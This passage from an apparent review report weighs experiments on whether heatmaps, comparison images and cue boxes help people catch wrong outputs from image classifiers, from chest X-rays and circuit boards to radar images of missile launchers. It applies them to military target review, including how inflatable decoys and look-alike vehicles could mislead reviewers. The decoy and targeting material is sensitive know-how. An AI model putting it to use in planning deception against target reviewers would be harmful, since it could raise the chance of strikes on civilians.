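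In a second experiment with the same design, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defects or lesions found and the share of sound boards or clear X-rays passed. In the last two rows, which were calculated for this report, following the software means accepting its output.

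| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

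In the factory, the heatmaps helped workers follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without the heatmaps.

The radiologists' overall accuracy improved too, but for a different reason. With heatmaps, they wrongly reported lesions in about 23 per cent of the clear X-rays, down from 32 per cent, but they found no more of the actual lesions. When the software was wrong, they overruled it less often than radiologists who saw only the score. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that heatmaps would help experts overrule wrong outputs, but this happened only in the factory.

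However, the software's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five boards and five X-rays. The radiologists' 7-point drop therefore amounts to about a third of an X-ray per person, and the workers' 10-point gain to about half a board. In each set, three of the five errors were false alarms and two were misses. A reviewer of detections would see only the false alarms, but the published rates combine them with the misses.

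Circuit boards also suit heatmaps unusually well. All faultless boards of a given type look the same, and every worker had a picture of one, according to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues. A worker could compare the marked component with the picture and see whether it was missing or wrong, without knowing how the software had reached its score. People recruited online, with no factory experience, gained 6.3 points from the same heatmaps, nearly as much as the workers.

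A target reviewer has no picture of what a forest clearing should look like. The closest thing to one is an earlier image of the same clearing, but comparing it with the current one would show only that a vehicle had arrived, not whether it was a launcher or a fuel tanker.

### Heatmaps that marked the bones

Heatmaps did much less to protect clinicians from a spurious cue. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of a patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were given each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

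As The Hospitalist reports, each clinician saw two cases without a model and then six with one. The model was sound in three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

One model was crudely biased and gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps came from a network trained to predict age, so they marked features such as bone density instead of the lungs.

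| | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they used the biased models. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still have been about 4 points less accurate than with no model. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions the patient did not have, which is the medical counterpart of accepting a wrong detection.

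This is the closest medical parallel to a heatmap that shows red on the gravel track and almost none on the vehicle. The misleading evidence was visibly outside the relevant part of the picture, and the viewers knew that pneumonia affects the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. Professional knowledge was evidently not enough to make them stop, just as a warning about possible cues was not enough for the people who judged the flawed dog classifier.

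One possible reason is that clinicians did not know what a heatmap on the bones meant. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand the explanation and what it communicates. Each participant also saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. An analyst who used the same ATR software every day would see many more heatmaps and might learn to recognise a bad one, especially after training with known errors, which the experiment did not test.

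### A marked region or a comparison image

Computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University and radiologists at the University of Maryland compared the two formats directly in 2022. They recruited 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, with the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in specialist training. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-ray cases and received advice after studying each one. The advice, supposedly from an AI assistant, was right in six cases and wrong in two.

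One group saw boxes on the X-ray marking the areas that supported the advice. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the assistant proposed. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good system, so the experiment compares the formats at their best rather than any real model's output.

| | Marked region | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
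| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Marked regions led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong both with and without marked regions, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Physicians rejected wrong advice more often than these figures suggest, because a physician could reject it and still miss the correct diagnosis. A target reviewer, however, can reject "missile launcher" without knowing what the vehicle is.

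The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for how closely the final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Physicians who saw marked regions agreed faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

The experiment had no group that received the advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either format made wrong advice more convincing than the advice alone. It does suggest that a comparison image slows people down a little without making them much better at catching errors. The image always showed the proposed diagnosis, so it gave the physician nothing to support an alternative. Neighbours drawn only from the predicted class have the same limitation.

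The benefit of marked regions varied a lot between cases. When the advice was correct, 64 per cent of physicians who saw a marked region identified a rib fracture, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a comparison image. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97 and 80 per cent. For a pneumonia in the upper right lung, physicians did about equally well with either format. Marking a region may have helped mainly by showing physicians where to look. An ATR detection already has a box around the vehicle, so a heatmap would probably help a target reviewer less.

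### When the heatmap looks better than the label

A heatmap can mark a sensible area when the software's label is wrong, or an irrelevant area when the label is right. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays, most of them not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the label alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The labels were right 70 per cent of the time. Three experienced radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was.

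This produces four combinations, which have close equivalents in target review:

| | Heatmap marks relevant evidence | Heatmap marks irrelevant areas |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | launcher, red on its canister | launcher, red on the tree line |
| Label is wrong | fuel tanker, red on its tank | timber lorry, red on the gravel |

Heatmaps tended to help when the heatmap and the label were both good or both poor. When only one of them was good, people were 4.9 points less accurate with a heatmap than with the label alone. On average across all the X-rays, the four displays did not differ significantly.

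The bottom-left case matters most for confusers and decoys, where the misleading evidence is on the object itself. Kayser and colleagues rated medical correctness, not faithfulness, so their results do not show whether more faithful heatmaps would have helped.

When the software was wrong, people who read a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw a heatmap. Participants still preferred the written explanations, and on average they judged the heatmap version to be 17 per cent less accurate than the text version, although both used the same classifier. Heatmaps may therefore have led to less unwarranted trust partly because people had a low opinion of them. The heatmaps were based on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, as coarse as the one that works poorly for small vehicles in satellite images.

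### How much experience helps

An experienced analyst might be harder to mislead than a trainee. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence on this, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, without explanations. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

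| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right or wrong |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% or 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% or 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% or 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

Experience gave stronger protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without the software's marks. Some of the marks were on the medical equivalent of confusers, harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, such as the funnel-shaped base of a small artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable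 both times. This result shows that experts can ignore a misleading mark, but nine readers are too few to show that they usually will.

Other work supports this, but not uniformly. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI assistance can lead to serious diagnostic errors and described young pathologists as the most vulnerable. By contrast, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared different forms of AI feedback and found no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers. Its participants used their own devices instead of clinical screens, and many of the qualified radiographers may have been close to the students in experience.

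These experiments measure the effect of wrong advice, not the effect of adding an explanation. They suggest that a test of ATR displays should report results separately for junior and senior analysts, because an average could hide a large effect on junior analysts.

### Skin, brain and emergency medicine

Trials in other branches of medicine have mostly found small gains or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with the software's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The average gain was statistically significant, but balanced accuracy combines accuracy on melanomas with accuracy on harmless moles, so it does not show how the dermatologists did when the software was wrong.

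*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes several further experiments. In one, thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time.

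Another experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, examined overreliance directly. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced it. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so poor heatmap software did not cause this result. In an eye-tracking experiment, physicians paid no more attention to heatmaps when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which might help explain such results.

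The best test of what happens outside the laboratory is a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses in response, although the model was highly accurate. Busy reviewers may ignore a display, in which case it would not prevent or cause errors.

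Some experiments with similar images have had better results, but they were much smaller. In one with 16 participants, a design that showed similar cases and was meant to make doctors stop and think raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system. The second design resembles showing a reviewer launchers and tankers side by side.

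Adding examples may not be enough. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) tested prototypes, together with scores for named visual features, on six radiology experts. The experts trusted a wrong prediction more when it came with an explanation, even though they regarded the model as a second opinion to be discussed. Six people are too few to establish how large this effect is, but it matches the results for lay people who judged dogs and digits with similar images beside them.

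### From X-rays to target review

Some conditions in these experiments resemble those of target review. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists spent about ten seconds on each X-ray, and lung lesions, like vehicles in satellite pictures, are often small and easy to overlook. Heatmaps did not slow those radiologists down, but in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, heatmaps raised the average time from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds. At that rate, a reviewer would need an extra hour for every 1,000 detections, which is an acceptable delay if the heatmap prevents errors.

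Rare targets are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects and lesions, at 14 per cent of the images, were more common than in the participants' normal work. If only 10 of 1,000 X-rays had a lesion and the radiologists performed as before, they would find about nine of the ten with or without heatmaps. Heatmaps would reduce the number of clear X-rays wrongly reported as having lesions from about 319 to 226, but only about 4 per cent of the lesions reported with heatmaps would be real. People may also behave differently when targets are this rare, so the calculation is only a rough guide to searching large areas of empty terrain.

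The consequences of error also differ. A radiologist who wrongly reports a lesion may send a healthy patient for an unnecessary scan, while missing a real one could delay treatment for cancer. Radiologists therefore have good reason to report lesions readily, and those in Senoner and colleagues' experiment did. In target review, wrongly confirming a target can lead to a strike on a civilian lorry. Analysts told to be strict might accept fewer wrong outputs than the radiologists did, although an explanation could still make them less cautious.

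Clinicians usually have other evidence to check the software against. Those in the Michigan experiment had each patient's symptoms and laboratory results, yet the biased models still misled them. An analyst may have earlier images or intercepted radio signals, but a reviewer who sees only a cropped picture and a label has less evidence than these clinicians had. In ordinary practice, doctors can also learn from a later scan, a biopsy or the patient's recovery, whereas analysts seldom get such feedback.

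Finally, imagery analysts may face deliberate deception, which radiologists do not. The harmless arteries in the aneurysm study resembled aneurysms by accident, and very experienced readers had probably seen many like them. Decoy builders can change their designs once reviewers learn to spot the old ones, so an analyst's experience with older inflatable launchers might be of little use for recognizing new ones.

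## Experiments with aerial, satellite and radar images

In the human experiments closest to target review, the software usually gave people a cue, such as a box around a suspected target. A cue shows where the software detected something, while an explanation is meant to show what the detection was based on. An ATR detection already comes with a box and a label, so experiments with cues show how people treat detections in overhead images without explanations. They can't show whether adding a heatmap or a row of similar images would help.

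### A missile launcher in radar images

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), describes a US Air Force experiment that closely resembles the launcher example. Twelve people tried to find a real Scud missile launcher in images from a fighter aircraft's radar. The launcher was 13 metres long but spanned only about ten pixels. Each image also contained a communications van and a lorry that resembled the launcher.

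Participants clicked on the spot where they thought the launcher was, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They saw 180 images without cues and the same 180 with four boxes each. The boxes marked places that stood out strongly from their surroundings. They came from a real detector, but had no type labels, scores or explanations, because the classifier that should have followed the detector lacked training images. One box was on the launcher in two-thirds of the images, and all four were on background in the rest. None of the participants had used radar in military operations, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such images.

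| Ground | Correct, no boxes | Correct, boxes | Confidence, no boxes | Confidence, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 95% | 94% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Road beside a line of trees | 80% | 83% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Scattered pines and bushes | 63% | 62% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| All images | 79% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The boxes left accuracy and speed unchanged but made people more confident. Confidence rose most for the scattered pines, where more than a third of the answers were wrong. See and colleagues consider this extra confidence a benefit, since operators have to keep making decisions in difficult conditions. In target review it could be a drawback, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

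People did not trust the boxes blindly, and the boxes raised average confidence only in images where they marked vehicles. When all four boxes were on background, average confidence was 3.9, slightly below the level without boxes, and among the pines it fell to 2.5. Even when boxes marked vehicles, the extra confidence was not always justified. Among the pines, when the boxes marked the launcher and the similar lorry but not the van, people found the launcher only 53 per cent of the time but rated their confidence at 4.3.

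See and colleagues conclude that a cueing system can be worse than none, because people found the launcher in only 71 per cent of the 60 images in which every box was wrong, compared with an unaided average of 79 per cent for all 180 images. But no vehicle had a box in those 60 images, and vehicles that a detector misses may well be harder for people to find too. The results on open ground also suggest that the sets of images differed in difficulty, because people found the launcher every time when all the boxes were wrong but only 86 per cent of the time when all three vehicles had boxes. Comparing the same 60 images with and without boxes would have separated the effect of the cues from the difficulty of the images.

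Every image contained a launcher, so participants chose between locations in the image and never had to decide whether a target was present. A reviewer who accepts or rejects a single detection has a different task, even with the same kind of image.

Earlier experiments that See and colleagues review suggest that cues help when few of them are wrong. In a 1986 simulation for the Air Force, people picked the right radar target 67 per cent of the time without cues. They did no better with cues that included three false alarms per image, but reached 90 per cent with one false alarm and 93 per cent with none. In a 1980 experiment with radar images of missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions, people found more than four false alarms distracting, but also found too few disconcerting.

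Two studies from 1990 and 1991 tested type labels instead of boxes. Software suggested which of seven classes of ship appeared in an infrared image, and people could accept the suggestion or choose another class. In the first study, people identified more ships correctly with the suggestions than without, even when only half the suggestions were right. In the second, which added time limits, the improvement was significant only when the software was right at least 70 per cent of the time. These figures combine correct and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how often a wrong label misled people.

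### The closest matching targets

An older experiment tested something much like a similar-image display. According to See and colleagues, Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) showed people simulated scenes with seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets, and distorted the scenes to imitate a noisy sensor. The software put a square around each suspected target, and people could ask for more information about it. One version showed the closest matching target, another added a confidence rating to that match, and a third showed the three closest matches in order of fit.

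The software always marked 90 per cent of the real targets, but its false-alarm rate was either 10 or 40 per cent. At the 10 per cent rate, people did best with the three closest matches. At the 40 per cent rate, they did worse with the three matches than with either of the other versions, but still better than with no software.

A likely reason is that the software compared every suspected object only with targets. A harmless object would then appear beside the three targets it most resembled, as happens when a display shows only examples of the predicted class. The result fits the experiments with dogs and birds, in which similar images made lay people more likely to accept wrong labels.

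All three versions offered at least one match, so the experiment does not show whether matches were better than squares alone. Silhouettes also lack the background and fine detail of a satellite picture. Most participants said that under time pressure they would prefer a single match with a confidence rating. In a follow-up experiment, participants using that version took about 25 per cent longer to decide than people without software, perhaps because they had to call up the extra information.

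### Shading that looks like a heatmap

Software can also colour an image according to how likely each part is to contain a target. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared such shading with boxes in seven experiments. Four used arrays of handwritten digits and simulated classifiers, and three used satellite photographs and a real neural network that searched for McDonald's restaurants.

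The network estimated the probability that a square of 100 × 100 pixels contained at least part of a restaurant. The program assigned this probability to the pixel at the centre of the square and repeated the process across a photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. It then smoothed the values and tinted the photograph red, more strongly where the probability was higher.

The result looks like a heatmap, but it has a different meaning:

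shading at pixel u = probability of a target in the square centred on u

heatmap at pixel u = effect of pixel u on the score of one chosen detection

Shading is therefore a cue that gives the reviewer something like a confidence score for every place in the image, but doesn't explain the scores. If the network recognises restaurants by the car parks around them, the squares containing the most car park may be centred on the building. The shading could then be reddest on the roof, while a faithful heatmap would mark the car park. In the launcher example, shading could cover the vehicle in red even if the model had responded to the gravel track. A reviewer who mistook this shading for a heatmap would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the vehicle.

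Kneusel and Mozer converted the photographs to greyscale because analysts look almost exclusively at black-and-white imagery. They recruited lay people online and compared photographs with shading, with red boxes and with no markings. The program drew a box wherever the smoothed probability peaked above 0.5, which gave an average of six boxes per photograph. No photograph contained more than one restaurant, so most of the boxes were wrong.

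In the fifth experiment, 84 people searched photographs that each contained one restaurant, and a buzzer sounded whenever they clicked in the wrong place. People who searched both shaded and plain photographs typically took 5.4 seconds with shading and 9.7 without. Those who searched photographs with shading and photographs with boxes typically took 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 with boxes. Shading also reduced the number of wrong clicks.

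The sixth experiment, with 90 people, added photographs without a restaurant and let people give up. The buzzer still alerted people to wrong clicks, so the experiment measured missed targets but not false acceptances. In the seventh, another 90 people marked one place or answered that there was no restaurant, and learned only afterwards whether they were right.

| Experiment and measure | Plain photograph | Boxes | Shading |
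|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth: wrong clicks per photograph | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Sixth: restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Sixth: time spent on photographs without a restaurant | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Seventh: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Seventh: sensitivity (d′) | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

Both cues helped people find restaurants, but shading helped more than boxes. In the sixth experiment, shading helped even with restaurants that the network had rated below 0.5, perhaps because a faint tint still drew some attention to them. In the seventh, people with either cue distinguished restaurants from other places better than the network did alone, but the advantage of shading over boxes was less certain (p = 0.057 for the difference in average d′).

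For target review, the more important question is whether the cues made people mark places that were not restaurants. Kneusel and Mozer write that both cues did so in photographs without a restaurant, but their d′ values imply the opposite. They treated each photograph as 100 separate patches and converted the share of photographs with a false mark into a rate per patch:

F(patch) = 1 − (1 − F(photograph))^(1/100)

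The published d′ values and the shares of restaurants found imply false marks on about 22 per cent of the plain photographs, 11 per cent of those with boxes and 9 per cent of those with shading. The d′ values are hard to reconcile with the written result, so it is unclear whether the cues increased false acceptances. These d′ values are also not comparable with those from other experiments because of the patch calculation.

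The participants searched whole scenes, and much of the benefit probably came from knowing where to look. A reviewer with a detection on screen already knows this. Shading might still help reviewers choose which of several detections to check first, but a number beside each box could do the same, and Kneusel and Mozer did not test that alternative.

### Wrong boxes and better models

Sandia National Laboratories studied how people respond to wrong boxes as part of its work on nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes two tasks chosen to represent safeguards work, which includes analyzing satellite imagery. Neither task used overhead images, and the boxes were simulated and came without explanations.

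In one task, people looked for a letter T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes on a cloudy grey background. They answered correctly 79 per cent of the time without help and did better with the software's boxes, even when only half of its outputs were right. Gastelum and colleagues conclude that developers could deploy a moderately good model without waiting for small improvements.

That advice may not apply to vehicles. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with the letter task. The people who worked without boxes were ordinary online workers, while those in the main test of model accuracy had a qualification for consistently good work, so some of the apparent gain may have come from better participants. Wrong boxes were also easy to dismiss, because participants could look inside and see whether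 the crossbar was centred. Judging whether a box in a radar image really contains a fuel tanker takes much more skill.

The main test had 208 participants and six versions of the software, with accuracies from 50 to 95 per cent. Participants were more accurate overall when the software was more accurate. When it failed to mark a T, they found the letter less than 70 per cent of the time, which was less often than people who had no software. They rejected nearly all the boxes that the weaker versions put around wrong letters, but a significantly smaller share of those from the best version.

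This is limited evidence that good software makes people careless about wrong boxes, because each user of the best version saw only two images that had no T but had a box around another letter. In a larger experiment with 587 participants, Matzen and colleagues tested software that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. When all the software's errors were of one type, people again tended to catch fewer errors as its accuracy rose, but the effect was not significant. Good software could plausibly make people careless, especially about targets it leaves unmarked, but how much it affects their ability to catch wrong detections is uncertain.

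Knowing how often the software fails might help people catch its errors. Among people whose software was right half the time, those who estimated this correctly gave the right answer on 85 per cent of its errors, compared with 67 per cent for those who thought it was more accurate. Most of the difference came from targets the software had not marked, and people who searched more carefully may simply have made better estimates. Warnings seem less promising. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, telling people to watch for a particular type of error had very little effect.

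The other task used ordinary photographs of industrial sites. People looked for cooling towers with curved sides among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam, using software that was right 80 per cent of the time. Wrong outputs made novices less accurate than they were without software. A small group of nuclear fuel experts did no worse with wrong outputs than with none, and correct outputs still helped them.

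Experience gave similar protection to the most experienced readers of brain scans. But cooling towers have a distinctive shape that the experts knew well, and Gastelum and colleagues expect that specialists who assess unfamiliar equipment may behave more like novices. An analyst who knows one country's launchers well could be in that position when checking another country's.

Gastelum and colleagues report that the Sandia team also tested the quality of explanations. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, the project's final report by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, is their reference for the details. The published summary covers types of error, model accuracy and expertise, but gives no result for explanations. The results for boxes do not show how people respond when a wrong box comes with a convincing reason.

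### Where radar analysts look

*Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, by Matzen, Haass and colleagues, describes an earlier Sandia experiment in which professional analysts viewed radar images without advice from software. Its saliency maps show which parts of an image stand out through contrast, edges and brightness; they do not explain a model.

The researchers tracked the eye movements of eight radar analysts, eight people who worked with radar images but did not search them for a living, and eight novices. Participants judged 20 pairs of images, each showing an ordinary radar image beside a map of changes between two radar passes. Half of the pairs contained a target, a particular kind of change in the scene.

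| Measure | Analysts | Experienced non-analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Time per pair | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time to first look at the target area | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of gaze in the target area | 57% | 42% | 27% |
| Variation in that share explained by how much the area stood out | 2% | 52% | 71% |

Novices looked at the target area more when it stood out visually, but for analysts this made almost no difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because the eye-tracking data cover only ten target images and seven or eight people per group, but the contrast between analysts and novices is large.

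A heatmap adds a conspicuous coloured patch to an image. If novices look at whatever stands out, the patch may strongly draw their eyes, whether or not it marks useful evidence. Analysts might be better at ignoring a misleading patch, but they might also ignore a useful one. Analysts reached the target area within about two seconds without help, so a heatmap that mainly directs their attention there would add little. The experiment did not show heatmaps to analysts, so it could not test these possibilities.

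Analysts may also rely on different evidence than the model does. The researchers expected analysts to ignore radar shadows, which stand out but help little in finding changes. A classifier that identifies vehicle types can base much of its score on the shadow, so its heatmap may mark something that an analyst has learned to ignore in other work.

### An explainable camouflage detector

*From Transparency to Agency*, Hogue's dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, compared two systems for finding camouflaged objects, a task related to military concealment. One was interactive and designed to explain its output, and the other was a simpler baseline. 150 people completed detection tasks with one of the systems and then answered standard questions about understanding, trust and ease of use.

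The explainable system seemed more interactive to users and engaged them more, but it did not significantly improve their understanding and raised their trust only modestly. Participants understood the systems' capabilities well but were only moderately willing to rely on the output. Hogue calls this the "understanding–trust gap".

Understanding was already high, so the explanations may have had little room to improve it. The two systems also differed in interactivity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The result gives buyers a reason not to treat analysts' enthusiasm at a demonstration as evidence that they understand the software better. It is weaker evidence about target review, because greater trust could lead a person to accept more correct detections, more wrong ones, or both.

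Hogue proposes giving users more control, for example by letting them select a region and adjust the detector's sensitivity. A prototype shows that this is feasible, but Hogue leaves it to future work to test whether it improves people's decisions. A reviewer could use such controls to crop out a gravel track and check whether the launcher is still detected.

### The missing test with imagery analysts

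None of these experiments gave imagery analysts heatmaps or similar images from a real ATR model and recorded which wrong detections the analysts accepted, so any estimate of the effect on analysts depends on evidence from other people or other images. That evidence is mixed. Heatmaps helped factory workers overrule wrong outputs but did not help radiologists do so.

Researchers could run such a test despite secrecy. *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document* (Malek, Brett and colleagues, 1999) describes a fictional military scenario that specialists built by placing vehicles from MSTAR radar images into separate MSTAR images of terrain. Almost all the analysts who worked through it believed the imagery was real. Researchers could use the same method to put chosen vehicles on chosen ground, creating detections that are wrong because of a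 known background cue. They would have to blend the images carefully, because a model might otherwise learn to recognise the edges of the pasted areas.

The exercise also shows that a realistic test should give analysts more than the image being checked. Analysts had 11 reference images, 11 mission images and written background information. They moved between studying the assignment, examining vehicles and preparing their report, and used the earlier reports to identify some objects. An experiment that shows only a cropped picture and a label would remove this other evidence, and could exaggerate the influence of a heatmap or a row of similar images.

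Analysts may not want a coloured overlay. Malek and colleagues had six working analysts rate 110 software features, and adding artificial colour to a grey image was one of only seven with an average rating below "useful". The survey is old and small, and that feature coloured images without explaining detections. Still, a test should let analysts switch the heatmap off and should record how often they do.

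The number of analysts needed is manageable. If reviewers accepted 40 per cent of wrong detections without heatmaps and 30 per cent with them, an experiment would need about 350 judgements of wrong detections for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Eight analysts, as many as in the eye-tracking study, could supply these by each judging about 45 wrong detections with heatmaps and 45 without. If one detection in five were wrong, each analyst would review about 450 detections, which would take some 70 minutes at the speed of Sandia's analysts. Differences between analysts would raise the number of judgements needed, and testing similar images would require a further set of detections.

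## Exercises and experiments with decoys and look-alike vehicles

Placing known vehicles on known ground would test how analysts handle errors caused by the background. Decoys need a separate test, because an explanation that reveals a background error could easily fail to reveal a well-made decoy.

### An accurate explanation of an inflatable launcher

Suppose the vehicle in the forest clearing is an inflatable decoy, and the detector labels it "missile launcher" with a confidence of 0.91. The model responded to the long cylinder, the cab and the outline, so a faithful heatmap is red on all three. The nearest stored images show real launchers because the decoy was built to look like them. Both displays accurately reflect the model's behavior but support the wrong label.

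If the vehicle were instead a timber lorry that the model had mislabelled because of the gravel track, red along the track on the heatmap would give the reviewer a reason to look again.

In an invented example, the heatmap is red on the vehicle for 90 per cent of real launchers, 90 per cent of decoys and 20 per cent of background errors. A reviewer who accepts only detections with red on the vehicle would reject 80 per cent of the background errors but only 10 per cent of the decoys, along with 10 per cent of the real launchers.

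| | Detections | Accepted | Share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 100 | 90 | 62% |
| Decoys | 50 | 45 | 31% |
| Background errors | 50 | 10 | 7% |

The heatmap helps the reviewer reject most of the background errors, which raises the share of real launchers from 50 per cent of all detections to 62 per cent of those accepted. But the share of decoys also rises, from 25 to 31 per cent. If all 100 wrong detections were decoys, the reviewer would accept 90 launchers and 90 decoys, so the heatmap would not help. It would do harm if the red on the cylinder also made the reviewer more confident.

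This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its weak point is the assumption that the decoy looks right in every detail the image can show. A cheap inflatable may have a sagging cylinder or no gap behind the cab. A heatmap could draw the reviewer's eye to the sag, and a picture of a real launcher beside it could make the fault obvious. Heatmaps are less likely to help when the clue is something missing. For example, an aircraft painted on concrete casts no shadow, but a heatmap would not reveal this because it shows only what raised the score.

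To test the argument, researchers could photograph real launchers, good and bad decoys, and ordinary lorries on the same patches of ground, including ground the model associates with launchers. Imagery analysts would judge the detections with a box and label alone, with a heatmap added, or with similar images added. If the argument is right, heatmaps should lead analysts to accept fewer lorries but no fewer good decoys. It would be wrong if analysts with either display rejected more good decoys and still accepted as many real launchers.

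The closest existing evidence is the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. Heatmaps made clinicians less accurate when the label or the heatmap was good, but not both. This supports the argument only weakly, because the result combines sensible heatmaps on wrong labels, which resemble the decoy case, with poor heatmaps on correct labels.

### Launchers and cargo carriers in simulated radar images

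*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, by See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), measured how well people can tell a launcher from another vehicle without help from software. The experiment, done for the US Air Force, tested nine airmen and one civilian. Two of the ten worked with radar images in their current jobs, four had used them in flight, and the rest had taken part in similar studies.

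The target was an eight-wheeled Scud missile launcher 13.4 metres long. The confuser was the M-548, a tracked cargo carrier 5.9 metres long that developers of ATR software often used in that role. The researchers simulated radar images at resolutions of 2 and 4 feet, with 15, 45 or 135 trees, and turned the launcher to five angles. Of the 312 images, 240 showed a launcher with up to three cargo carriers, 60 showed only a carrier and 12 showed no vehicle. Each person judged the whole set five times, making 1,560 judgements. They said whether a launcher was present and how sure they were, and if they thought one was, they clicked on it.

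| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Launchers found and correctly marked | 93% |
| False alarms | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.4 |
| Where people clicked when they reported a launcher in an image that had one: on the launcher | 99.3% |
| On a cargo carrier | 0.5% |
| On something else | 0.2% |

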